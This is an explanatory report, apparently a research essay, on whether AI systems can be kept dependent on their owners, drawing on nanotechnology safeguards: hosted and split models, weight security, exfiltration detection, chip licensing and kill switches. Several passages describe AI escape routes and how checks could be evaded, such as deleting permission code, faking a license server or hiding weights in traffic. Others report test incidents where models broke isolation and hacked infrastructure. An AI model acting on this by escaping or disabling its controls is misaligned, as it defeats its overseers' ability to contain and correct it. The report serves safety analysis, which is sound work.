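Hintze also had a larger model, with 0.6 billion parameters, teach a new one from its own writing. The student recovered only about a third of the teacher's performance on standard tests, and the process took two days on a high-end chip. Evolving a population of capable models this way would currently take far too much computing.

So an AI replicator probably wouldn't evolve by accident in the way the drafters feared. But they cared about evolution because it could help a machine escape its safeguards, and an AI agent can change its behavior without evolving. It can write new software or learn from a failed attempt. It might also copy its weights exactly and then train the copy on new material. Hintze didn't test this last method, but he thinks it would produce a lineage that inherits what its members have learned. Encryption and exact copying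 don't prevent these changes.

### Which arguments carry over

The best argument against accidental gray goo, that a useful factory machine has no reason to move around outdoors or digest leaves, doesn't work for AI. Customers want agents that can use networks, write and run software, manage cloud computers and make purchases, so developers sell them. An agent built for ordinary office work may therefore already have most of the abilities on the Center's list. For an accident to happen, the agent would still have to start copying itself against its owner's wishes, but nobody would first have to add an ability it didn't need for its work.

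Phoenix and Drexler's argument that manufacturers would choose factories because they were cheaper is also weaker for AI. Providers run more copies to serve more customers, and in the Shanghai load test, an agent that added copies counted as having done its job. Market forces may still favor keeping those copies under the provider's control, but they don't discourage copying itself.

The June 2000 rule that replicators must not be *capable* of replicating in an uncontrolled environment applies better to AI. The 2023 definition of autonomous replication left out the ability to steal weights from the developer, because the researchers wanted a measure that would still be useful if somebody else had leaked or stolen the weights. The Foresight group similarly preferred machines that couldn't function outside containment to machines that could but were well contained. A developer that relies only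 on good security is using the second approach.

Jacobstein's later distinction between copying and autonomy also applies to AI. It raises the practical question of what a copy of any given AI system would need that it couldn't find, buy or steal. Chips are a poor answer for small models and are becoming a worse one for large models. For a hosted model, the weights are a better answer, because an agent that only sends requests to the provider has no access to them.

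## Can an AI be built so that an essential part never leaves its owner?

In a broadcast nanomachine, the plan stays at the factory and the machine makes only the movements that people instruct it to make. The closest AI equivalent keeps some or all of a model's weights on the owner's computers, so that any part running elsewhere stops working when the owner stops responding to its requests. This comparison is an inference. The engineers who build such systems mostly want to protect trade secrets or customers' privacy, and few mention self-replication.

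### The hosted model

Anyone who uses a hosted model already depends on its owner in this way, because the provider runs the model and sends back only the text. According to *SpliTEE* (2026), a proposal for keeping users' requests private, this arrangement easily keeps the weights from the user.

An agent built on a hosted model works the same way. Its software runs on the customer's computer and sends the model a description of the task. It gets back an instruction such as "open this file", carries it out, and reports the result so the model can choose the next step. If the software copied itself, every copy would still need the provider for every step, as the copies using hosted models did in the Shanghai load test.

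Hall's arm depends on its transmitter in much the same way, but the arm receives only commands for tiny movements. A hosted model can send back a complete program that will keep running after the provider closes the account, so hosting contains the model but not everything it writes. A copied agent still needs a model, but its software might switch to another company's, much as germanium might replace the tin in Freitas and Merkle's assembler.

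The owner's main advantage is being able to cut off access, but it can act quickly only after it notices something wrong. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had been using models they weren't supposed to, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and that nobody took any weights. By then, the contractors' access had been open for several weeks.

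If the weights had been stolen, the owner would have had nothing to switch off. The thief could also have changed the model. When Google DeepMind (2025) updated its safety framework, it pointed out that access to a model's weights allows people to remove most of the model's safeguards.

### Training a substitute

People can approximate a hosted model without seeing its weights by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of doing this on an industrial scale. The agencies estimate that the companies took billions of tokens from American models over millions of requests, saving time and money.

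The advisory's list of models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 oddly includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. The broader claim that models are trained this way is easier to believe, because American companies report it too. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an effort that began in July 2026 to extract its models' protected reasoning, which the company withholds from final answers. The operators obtained it by using the models, without breaking the company's encryption or compromising a database.

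Distillation trains a different model to approximate the original rather than copying it, and training a capable one takes a lot of computing. A company or a government is therefore more likely to use it than an agent trying to escape. But if the imitator publishes the new model's weights, as DeepSeek did with R1, anyone can run it without a provider.

Providers can make distillation harder, but they can't stop answering questions, because they sell answers. The three agencies suggest that providers subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. That would presumably worsen both the imitation and the answers given to wrongly suspected customers.

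### An agent that can't read its own weights

A provider can also keep the weights from the agent itself, even when the agent works inside the data center, by splitting the system into three parts. Inference servers hold the weights and run the model, which turns text into more text. A control program picks out any commands in each response. A sandbox, which is an isolated virtual computer, runs those commands and returns the results as text.

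An agent can use its weights without being able to read them, just as a calculator can add numbers without being able to print its own circuit diagram. The weights determine every command the agent gives, but the commands run on a machine that doesn't have the weights. If the agent asks for a list of all files, it gets only the sandbox's files.

Under Jacobstein's definition, an agent whose essential part stays with its owner lacks half of what an autonomous replicator needs. It may have plenty of computers, but it doesn't have the plan it would need to copy. The agents in the 2024 Fudan experiment had access to everything they needed to replicate, so their success doesn't show that an agent could overcome this separation.

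People who run an open-weight model at home could set it up in the same way, with the model under one user account and the agent's commands under another. That would help if the agent started copying itself by accident, but not if the owner wanted it to spread, since the owner controls the permissions.

The weakness of this design is that it usually relies on a permission to keep the agent from a part stored on the same company's network. If the software that checks permissions has a fault, the agent may get the part back. Developers who use agents for AI research also have a reason to make exceptions, because some of those agents will have to train or examine models. A developer could let an agent order a training run without receiving the resulting file, but every such service adds another way for the protection to fail.

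### Splitting the model

The third design divides the weights between the user's computer and a server, so that neither can produce a word by itself. A typical language model is a stack of similar layers. For each token, a layer takes in a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, changes it, and passes it to the next layer. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) describes the simplest split, in which the user's computer runs the first layers and sends the hidden state to the server, which runs the rest. *RAC* (2026) uses a three-part version, in which the user's computer runs the first and last layers and the cloud runs those in the middle.

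Suppose the hidden state has 8,192 numbers and each takes two bytes. Then every token requires the first computer to send

8,192 × 2 = 16,384 bytes,

or about 16 kilobytes. In the three-part version, the server sends the same amount back. At 20 tokens a second that is about 330 kilobytes a second each way, which an ordinary home connection can handle.

The delay is a bigger problem. The model needs each token before it can start the next one, so every token takes its own trip across the network and back. If the round trip takes 50 milliseconds, the fastest possible output is

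1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 tokens per second,

before either computer has done any calculating. If the calculations take another 30 milliseconds, the speed falls to 12.5.

For long documents, the difficulty is the amount of data. The model reads a prompt all at once, so it needs only one trip, but the hidden states for 10,000 tokens total 164 megabytes and would take 13 seconds to send at 100 megabits a second. A hosted model would need only the text itself, which is about 40 kilobytes.

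In *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, Cunningham (2026) measured a real system of this kind. He kept the first two and last two layers of Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, on his own computer and ran the other 28 in the cloud. With a round trip of 80 to 85 milliseconds, he got between 7.8 and 10.9 tokens a second, while the delay alone would have allowed about 12. Guessing several tokens ahead and checking them together gained only 20 to 30 percent more tokens per trip on average. For a 20-millisecond round trip, he projected 15 to 19 tokens a second, far below the 50 that the network would allow, because other overheads matter more at that speed.

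Ten tokens a second is faster than most people read, so a split model would be fast enough for conversation. An agent that needed 100,000 tokens to finish a job would take almost three hours. A provider that only wanted to keep its weights secret would do better to host the whole model.

Cunningham instead wanted to stop the cloud company from reading the user's text. His protection weakens if the company can obtain the layers that run on the user's computer, and it could download those layers for a public model like Mistral 7B. He therefore recommends altering them. Likewise, an owner couldn't contain a model by withholding layers that anyone can download.

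Splitting a model across computers doesn't make it dependent on an owner, either. Cunningham mentions Petals, a system in which volunteers' computers each run part of a 176-billion-parameter model. No single computer has to hold the whole model, but nobody withholds any part of it.

### How much has to be missing?

Splitting a model keeps it under its owner's control only if people who have the released part can't recreate the rest. If the owner of an 80-layer model keeps back a single layer, everyone else has the other 79 and needs to train only one replacement. Keeping back 40 layers would be much safer, but there doesn't seem to be an established minimum between the two.

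*SLIP* (2024) comes closest to an answer. It selects what to withhold by importance as well as by layer, using singular value decomposition, a standard method for rewriting a table of numbers as a sum of simpler tables ranked by how much each contributes. The owner keeps the critical part of certain layers and gives away the rest. A cryptographic protocol then lets the two sides run the model together without revealing the owner's part.

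The guarantee depends on a hypothesis that every large language model has a "safe decomposition", a way to divide it so that the part given away doesn't reveal the part kept back. The researchers offer evidence for this but no general proof. *SLIP* also doesn't prevent anyone from imitating the model by training on its outputs.

The cost of recreating the missing part is probably a better measure of protection than its size. If recreating it costs nearly as much as training the whole model, the published part is of little use to someone trying to copy the model. If it costs 1 percent as much, the owner has given away most of the model's value, even if the missing part is large. The cost can also fall after release, as training gets cheaper and other developers publish similar models.

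Some designs hide the withheld part in a protected area of the user's device. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) reviews many of them, and *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) finds weaknesses in systems that shield only part of a model. These designs provide weaker separation because the withheld part has already left its owner, and only the hardware keeps the user from reading it.

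El Feghali and Patel (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, withhold something much smaller, a secret key that rearranges how a model's weights work to unlock further abilities. They publish the complete set of weights, which behaves as an ordinary model without the key. They report that the lock resists attempts to recover the further abilities by more training, and that part of the key isn't enough to open it. But the design doesn't stop anyone from running or copying the public version, and if the whole key leaked, it would unlock every copy already downloaded.

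### Keeping the weights in the building

All of these designs fail if somebody steals the part the owner keeps. When Anthropic introduced stronger protections, called ASL-3, for its models in May 2025, it described more than 100 security controls. Many are standard precautions, such as requiring a second person to approve access to the weights. A less common one limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights.

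This control works because the weights are large. A thief could easily carry enough tin for many assemblers, but a large model's weights are like a vitamin needed in bulk. By February 2026 Anthropic was describing model weights as "multi-terabyte". Copying two terabytes takes about four and a half hours at a gigabit a second, but more than 18 days at 10 megabits a second. Copying a small model of 60 gigabytes would take only about 13 hours even at the slower rate.

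A company can't cut the data leaving its servers to zero, because the servers have to answer customers. If a million people each receive 20 tokens a second, at about four bytes a token, the provider sends out 80 megabytes a second. Somebody who controlled the servers might hide pieces of the weights in that traffic. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a separate server that checks whether the model would have given each response. The researchers calculate that this would slow a hidden leak by a factor of about 200, so a leak that would have taken two days would take over a year. They present it as one defense among several, because it detects hidden messages but doesn't by itself prevent them.

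*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a later version of the check that can run after every response while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level. In tests of 250 responses each, it still missed some leaks of a few hundredths of a bit per token. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking two terabytes would take about 5 × 10¹⁴ tokens, but leaking a 256-bit key would take fewer than 9,000. This kind of check therefore protects a large missing part much better than a small one.

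The laboratories don't promise to stop every attacker. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists three kinds that its ASL-3 protections don't cover: state programs that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing, and insiders who are sophisticated or have lasting access to systems that handle the weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry adopt much stronger security for models that could automate AI research, roughly the fourth of five levels defined by the research organization RAND, but Anthropic won't commit to doing this alone. In April 2026, Google DeepMind moved to a standard it calls Security Level 2+ for misuse risks. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes this as RAND's second level with extra protection against insiders and well-funded criminals.

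Security at RAND's fifth level could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for data centers that would meet that level. The draft is a useful first step, but it doesn't mean that any data center meets the level yet.

The weights are also kept in several places, and each one gives a thief another target. Anthropic serves its main models directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and it has versions on Amazon's classified clouds for the US government. Some developers have kept weights on researchers' laptops, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, though the speaker expected this to become less common.

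Even perfect security for the weights would not protect the knowledge of how to make them. RAND points out that a company can gather its weights on secured servers, but its methods also exist in documents, conversations and people's heads. A competitor who learned them could train a similar model from scratch. This would take far more money than copying a file, so keeping the weights secret still delays competitors.

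### Who guards the central computer?

The nanotechnologists worried about people seizing the transmitter in a broadcast design, but they never proposed that the machines help run it. AI developers use their models to write software and do research inside the company, so a model may be working on the systems its owner uses to contain it.

Attempts to contain AI models have already failed. In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests, OpenAI models got past the controls isolating them from the internet and compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure, and OpenAI then tightened access to model weights, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Anthropic and Meta also reported models hacking real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

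An agent without permission to read its weights is therefore contained only if it also can't take over the computers that enforce the permission. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new controls meant to prevent a single break-in from giving a model access to the internet or to other internal networks. The company also monitors its most capable models more closely while they train or use tools. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the work.

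At a gigabit a second, 450 gigabytes could get out in an hour, more than a fifth of a two-terabyte model. At a hundredth of that speed, the loss would be 4.5 gigabytes, about 0.2 percent. The alarm and the speed limit are therefore much more useful together than either is alone, as long as the model can't change the limit.

OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing it watches, and expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, "including defending against other models". People can't read everything that thousands of agents write, so there may be no good alternative. But if the monitoring model and the agent come from similar training, they may share a mistake or a bad motive. Their failures wouldn't be independent, so adding more monitors of the same kind would help less than adding independent ones. A speed limit on a cable has the advantage of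 not depending on any model's judgment.

Under its policy, Anthropic also counts AI systems among the insiders it needs to watch. In the May 2026 version of its safety roadmap, the company thought AI could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It set July 2027 as the target for a broad improvement in security, though it expected to have met most of its goals by the time such AI arrived. It had also looked at isolated networks, which would come closer to a true broadcast design than permissions do, but doubted they were feasible within one to two years. The first AI systems able to do most of a laboratory's research may therefore work on networks still connected to the outside world.

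## Can an AI be made to stop when outside permission runs out?

Keeping a model's weights in the owner's building contains the model only until somebody takes them out. The nanotechnologists also planned for machines that had already escaped. Such a machine might stop when it ran out of an artificial vitamin, reached a set date, or lost a signal, and each safeguard has a rough counterpart in AI. An owner can encrypt the weights so that only approved chips can unlock them. A manufacturer can build chips that need a renewed license to keep working. Either can also make a system shut down when a regular signal stops arriving. Researchers have proposed these mechanisms mainly for theft, chip smuggling and arms control, so applying them to an AI that copies itself is mostly an inference.

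### A check that anyone can delete

Suppose a developer programs the software that runs a model to contact the company's server for permission every hour and shut down if it gets no answer. This works on an honest customer. But the check is only a few lines of code, and anyone who copies the system can delete them or set up a fake server that always grants permission. An AI agent that writes software could do the same. The model would still work, because the check is in the software that runs it and not in the weights.

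An assembler needs tin because the tips of its tools contain it, so removing that need would require inventing another tool that does the same chemistry. A thief would also have to find more tin for every new assembler, whereas a person who removes a software check once can copy the altered version indefinitely.

A developer could instead train the model to refuse to work without a fresh code. But people who have the weights can usually train this behavior away, as they can with other safeguards.

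Software must therefore depend on something its copies can't carry with them, such as a secret key or a physical chip. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* makes a similar point about monitoring AI. Purely mathematical proofs of what a computer has done still take an enormous amount of computation at this scale, and without protection in the hardware there are many cheap ways to tamper with the monitoring.

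### Locking the weights to a chip

Encryption turns a file of weights into what looks like random noise, and a key of 32 bytes turns it back. To keep that key away from unapproved machines, the owner can use attestation, in which a chip proves what it is before it receives anything secret. In outline:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret identity key into each chip, where the chip's buyer can't read it.
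2. When the chip starts, it produces a signed report of which chip it is and what software it has loaded.
3. The owner of the weights checks the signature and compares the report with a list of approved chips and software.
4. If everything matches, the owner sends the decryption key in a form that only this chip can read.
5. The chip decrypts the weights inside a protected area, which RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes as isolated from the rest of the computer, including its operating system.

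Someone who copied the encrypted file to another computer would have a few terabytes of unreadable data, however many ordinary chips they owned. Requiring a key satisfies the 2004 Foresight rule much better than requiring chips in general, because the key is available only where the owner deliberately provides it.

Companies already sell much of this. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which the main processor and the GPU, the chip that runs the model, each produce a signed report. The GPU releases its session keys only after the whole chain of reports has been verified. The Blackwell system, described in August, also encrypts the links between GPUs, whereas in April Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, still considered the lack of support for several GPUs at once the central limitation.

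However, the weights must be decrypted before the model can run. *CloakLM* (2026) points out that on Nvidia's recent chips they sit unencrypted in the GPU's main memory. Access controls keep other programs out of that memory, but encrypting it would slow every step of the calculation. Thiergart and colleagues add that the manufacturers' security claims don't cover physical attacks, and that current chips can't stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations to extract data.

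An owner can encrypt each chip's copy of the model weights with a different key, so a stolen key decrypts only one copy. But anyone who reads the decrypted weights once has a version that needs no key.

Attestation also gives permission only at the start, so if the operator never switches the machine off, the model could keep running long after the owner has changed their mind. The owner could fix this by approving only software that deletes the key and the weights unless a fresh approval arrives. This check is still software and can be removed, but removing it changes the report the chip produces. As long as the hardware is sound, the altered system would never receive the key.

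### Chips that need a license

A government or manufacturer can also put the lock on the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls this offline licensing and divides it into three parts. A license is a signed message that allows a certain amount of computing. A meter counts how much of that computing the chip has used. When the license runs out, a throttle slows or stops the chip.

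The signature prevents the chip's operator from writing their own licenses. A serial number stops them from reusing an old license, and a device number stops them from using one license on many chips. Intel On Demand is a commercial precedent, since it makes customers buy licenses to unlock features of a chip they already own. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would also let data centers without an internet connection receive licenses on physical media.

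*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes the most detailed design, which places thousands of small "security blocks" across each chip. Each block generates a random number it has never used before and sends it to the license issuer, which returns a signed license for that number. If the signature is valid, the block adds to a stored allowance, which falls by one with every operation. The allowance is zero whenever the chip powers on. When it reaches zero, the block stops doing some small, essential job, such as sending data left or right, and the chip's results become useless.

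Petrie's blocks act when no signal arrives, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is offline, physically shielded and in an unknown place. This is a dead man's switch, and it works like the robot that cuts its own power when the transmitter stops.

A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so adding 10,000 blocks to a chip with 80 billion transistors would increase the total by less than 0.5 percent. To cut them out with a focused ion beam, an attacker would have to make thousands of precise edits to every chip, and most common ion-beam tools are too coarse for the newest chips. The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret billion-dollar project trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips. An escaped AI with no human accomplices couldn't open a chip, so this lock might hold better against it than against a government. Such an AI would more likely attack the issuer,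 whose keys are stored on computers.

### How long should a license last?

Suppose a license lasts seven days, the chip renews it only when it expires, and the issuer withdraws permission at a random moment. The chip then runs for at most seven more days, and for three and a half on average. A chip that does 10¹⁵ operations a second could perform

10¹⁵ × 604,800 ≈ 6 × 10²⁰

operations in the full week. Ansari notes that the European Union presumes a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. About 16,500 chips working flat out could do that much in the week after their permission ended.

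For an AI that copies itself, the number of copies it can make in a week matters more. If the population doubled every three days, it would grow about fivefold in that time, provided the new copies could find licensed chips. A week's delay is tolerable for something that copies this slowly, but it would be far too long for Drexler's replicator, which copies itself in a thousand seconds.

Shorter licenses reduce the delay but make outages worse. The table assumes that chips renew only at expiry and that their expiry times are spread evenly.

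| License length | Average run after withdrawal | Most operations per chip after withdrawal | Chips that stop during a 12-hour outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ | All |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 8.6 × 10¹⁹ | 50% |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 6.0 × 10²⁰ | 7% |
| 30 days | 15 days | 2.6 × 10²¹ | 1.7% |

Chips could keep running through most outages by renewing their licenses early. A chip that gets a new seven-day license every day always has at least six days left, so a six-day outage wouldn't stop it. But after a withdrawal it would run for six and a half days on average, instead of the three and a half it would average if it renewed only when each license expired. A chip receives nothing whether the issuer has refused a license or a cable has broken, so any chip that can run through a six-day outage can also run for six days after somebody has tried to stop it.

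Petrie favors licenses that last for days, which would leave time to restore contact by satellite or by carrying storage devices to the site. Issuers could keep the long license for cases where contact is lost and also send a signed order when they need an immediate stop. This would work well with a cooperative operator, but an escaped copy would try to block the order.

Forzani's Princeton senior thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (2026), describes a circuit designed to make a stop order harder to block. The circuit monitors data on its way to the GPU's memory and disables the chip when it recognizes a 64-byte authenticated message. Somebody could hide the message in ordinary-looking sentences that the model reads, but Forzani found those sentences unusual enough for software to detect. The circuit also wouldn't stop a copy of the model that never read the message.

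### What a licensed chip can still do

Most of these proposals license the chip, regardless of what it is running. If an AI agent broke into a company's data center, the company would probably keep renewing the licenses for the chips the agent was using. The issuer would keep approving them until somebody noticed the intruder and reported which chips were affected. Licensing therefore helps most with stolen chips and uncooperative owners, and less with an AI that copies itself from one legitimate computer to the next.

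Petrie suggests that future licenses could let a chip run only particular weights or approved workloads. That would be much closer to an artificial vitamin, because an unapproved copy couldn't run even on a licensed chip. It would also be far more intrusive, since the issuer would decide which programs people could run.

To stop a small AI agent, a chip whose license has expired has to slow almost to a halt. Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which GPUs fall to 1 percent of their normal performance when the license expires. That would ruin a large training run. But a model with 9 billion parameters needs roughly 18 billion operations to produce a token, so a chip reduced to 10¹³ operations a second could in principle still produce more than 500 tokens a second. Limiting memory transfers as well, an option O'Gara and colleagues mention, would slow the model much further.

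Counting operations instead of time has a similar problem. A "seven-day" allowance lasts seven days only if the chip runs at full speed, so an agent that used a tenth of the chip's capacity could make it last 70 days. A meter that counts clock cycles would mostly prevent this, because the clock keeps running while the chip is idle.

### Who holds the keys?

In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, NVIDIA argues that building an off switch into a GPU would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It compares the idea to buying a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. NVIDIA also cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993 with a backdoor for its own use. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip.

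Thousands of independent blocks address the risk of a single fault inside the chip, but they all depend on the same issuer for licenses. Anyone who stole the issuer's signing keys could write unlimited licenses, and if an attacker destroyed every copy of the keys, all the chips would stop permanently. Petrie proposes keeping backups in different places, using separate keys for separate batches of chips, and requiring a quorum of several parties to sign a license.

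A larger quorum makes it harder to forge a license with stolen keys but easier to block one. If any three of five parties can sign, a thief needs three keys, and it takes three parties to block a license. If all five must sign, a thief needs all five keys, but any one party can switch off everybody's chips by not signing.

The power to shut down chips remotely may be the biggest obstacle. Ansari expects many governments to refuse to buy chips that a foreign authority could disable, and considers remote shutdown politically speculative even where it is technically plausible. Sharing control between countries might help, but nobody has built a prototype, and it isn't clear what should happen when one of the signers doesn't respond. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that regulators with too much information about chips and too much control over them could hold back legitimate work or intrude on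 people's freedoms. These objections are stronger than the comparison with the Clipper Chip, because a license issuer needs the power to stop people's computers but doesn't need to read their data.

Some users can't tolerate a stop. NVIDIA points out that its GPUs are in CT scanners, MRI machines and air-traffic radar. Most of these could be left out of a licensing scheme, since high-end data-center AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced in 2023, according to O'Gara and colleagues. But a hospital or an electricity company may also rely on a model in an outside data center. It needs a fallback anyway, because data centers fail for other reasons, and the issuer could give it a longer license. A permanent exemption would be riskier, because exempt chips would be the best place for a self-copying AI to run.

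### What exists today

Ansari rates 20 ways of governing AI through hardware, from those regulators could use now to those that are only concepts. Embedded off-switches are in the category "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Forzani's circuit, finished the same month, is a step toward a prototype. He tested it in chip-design code for two GPU platforms but didn't manufacture it, and it reacts to a message rather than to the absence of one.

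A more ambitious program, commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, would add a second processor to supervise the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) introduces this "guarantee processor", which sits with the chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure and could erase its secrets or permanently disable the chip if somebody broke in. Because its rules are programmable, governments could agree on new ones later without replacing the hardware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers versions ranging from software and firmware changes to retrofitted parts and entirely new chips. The designers are confident that some version is feasible, but according to Ansari they expect strong physical security to take several years.

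Ansari cites an estimate that the leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. A project that began now would therefore finish between 2032 and 2034. Firmware updates could be ready sooner, but they are easier to attack.

In the meantime, companies keep making chips without the feature, and nobody can add security blocks to a finished chip. The rapid growth of computing makes this less serious. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued for four years after every new chip had the feature, the older ones would provide less than 4 percent of the total. There would still be enough of them to run many small models, which can also run on household devices that no current proposal would license.

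### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers have considered expiring permission but so far have settled for tracking. In May 2025, Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster was planning a bill to track AI chips and keep unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, introduced that month, included tracking but left blocking unlicensed chips for later. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, it would have required location checks within 180 days. The Commerce and Defense Departments would then have studied stronger measures, such as throttling, which the government could have made compulsory within two years.

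Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the chip security bill by voice vote on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a cofounder of the server company Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to China. That version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a way of telling whether exported chips have been illegally diverted. Inspections, certifications by an American company, or a "ping" test would satisfy the requirement. A ping test estimates roughly how far away a chip is by measuring how long a signal takes to reach it and return.

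None of these methods stops a chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the clause it quotes says only that nobody may read the bill as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders the chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", so manufacturers could still add one.

In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that senators would attach the measure to the annual defense bill. It was still under negotiation on November 18, when Rehman wrote in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that she expected the final text in December. She objected that the inspections need only be "periodic", so a smuggler who knew the date could prepare.

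In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Foster has since said that Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Foster plans to return to his original idea in the new year with a stricter bill that would require an advanced GPU to have a verified license before it could connect.

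## Will AI developers choose dependent designs without being forced to?

The Foresight group asked nanotechnologists to give up very little, because a factory would probably make goods more cheaply than free-ranging replicators could. If AI that depends on its owner were also the better product, most developers would build it anyway, and a voluntary rule would change little. In 2019 Drexler argued something close to this. His argument was about machines that improve themselves, though, and only part of it applies to machines that copy themselves.

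### Removing the "self-"

Many researchers expected advanced AI to arrive as a single agent that repeatedly rewrites itself to become more capable. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) instead proposed a large collection of AI services, each of which does a limited job with limited resources and then stops. His main example is a translation system. It might need to know a great deal about history, engineering and psychology, but its task ends with the last sentence of the text, and using more computers than it needs would only add to the cost.

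In this model, improvement comes from services that do AI research. Drexler divided the research into tasks such as suggesting designs, testing systems and monitoring them in use. As developers automate more of these tasks, they get better tools for automating the rest. Progress can therefore keep speeding up without any system redesigning itself. Because the services include developing new services, Drexler thought that together they could eventually do any job a general agent could.

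Drexler also saw no practical benefit in putting every ability into one self-modifying agent, which he thought would be harder and riskier than building separate services. Customers pay for a car that drives itself or a spacecraft design that works, and no single job needs every ability. A company can build each service from the abilities it needs and test them separately. He also thought leaders would have little reason to hand over their biggest decisions. A missile defense has to react faster than a person can, but a strategy lasts for years, so leaders have time to choose. An AI that can make excellent decisions can give them a list of excellent options instead.

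The blogger Peter McCluskey reviewed the report in *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019) and compared it with Drexler's earlier work. He thought Drexler was removing the "self-" from self-improvement, much as nanofactories had removed it from self-replication. A nanofactory can make parts for a better nanofactory, and AI services can produce better AI services, but no single machine does everything in either case. The AI researcher Richard Ngo had drawn the same parallel 18 days earlier in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). McCluskey suspected that Drexler's background in nanotechnology had influenced his views on AI, but added that this doesn't suggest much about who is right.

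The parallel is a good one, but a dependent design lacks something it needs, and a limited service may have everything it needs to do its small job. If a company published the weights of a translation system, anyone could copy it, and the copies would work without the company. The system would still be very unlikely to spread by itself, because a program that only translates text can't rent a server. Accidental gray goo was so unlikely for the same reason, as nobody would build a factory machine that could digest leaves. This kind of safety lasts only as long as customers want products without the extra abilities.

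### Who would want the agent?

McCluskey thought it was "pretty clear" that most nanotechnology developers would prefer the factory, because it was safer and had few disadvantages. He found the incentives in AI less clear, since agents might turn out to have real benefits. He used the example of curing cancer, a problem Drexler wanted people to divide into smaller tasks, checking that each was acceptable. This might delay a cure by hours or by months compared with an agent working alone. McCluskey expected most people to accept that delay, but he found the example "close enough to be unsettling". A company racing a competitor might be less willing to accept the delay.

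Drexler also assumed that fairly responsible organizations would develop AI services well before anyone else could build something equally powerful. McCluskey found this assumption plausible but considered it one of the weakest parts of the analysis. He was around 50 percent confident that AI services and a normal degree of vigilance would be enough to avoid a global catastrophe.

Ngo thought that if the model's services were powerful, each would be hard to make safe, and if they were weak, they would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a single agent. His example was writing his own blog post, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and keep revising it. He couldn't see how separate services would share that work. He also expected people to lose their place in the process because it would be more efficient without them. If a chief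 executive can't improve on an AI's advice, a company has little reason to keep one, and somebody may eventually tell the combined system to "maximise shareholder value".

Drexler expected that people would be able to use powerful services to prepare defenses before powerful agents appeared. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, questioned this in a comment on a summary by the AI researcher Rohin Shah, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*. Dai asked why somebody wouldn't build an agent out of the services as soon as they existed. It might only take connecting a service that makes plans to the internet and to a service that carries them out. In that case there would be almost no time to prepare.

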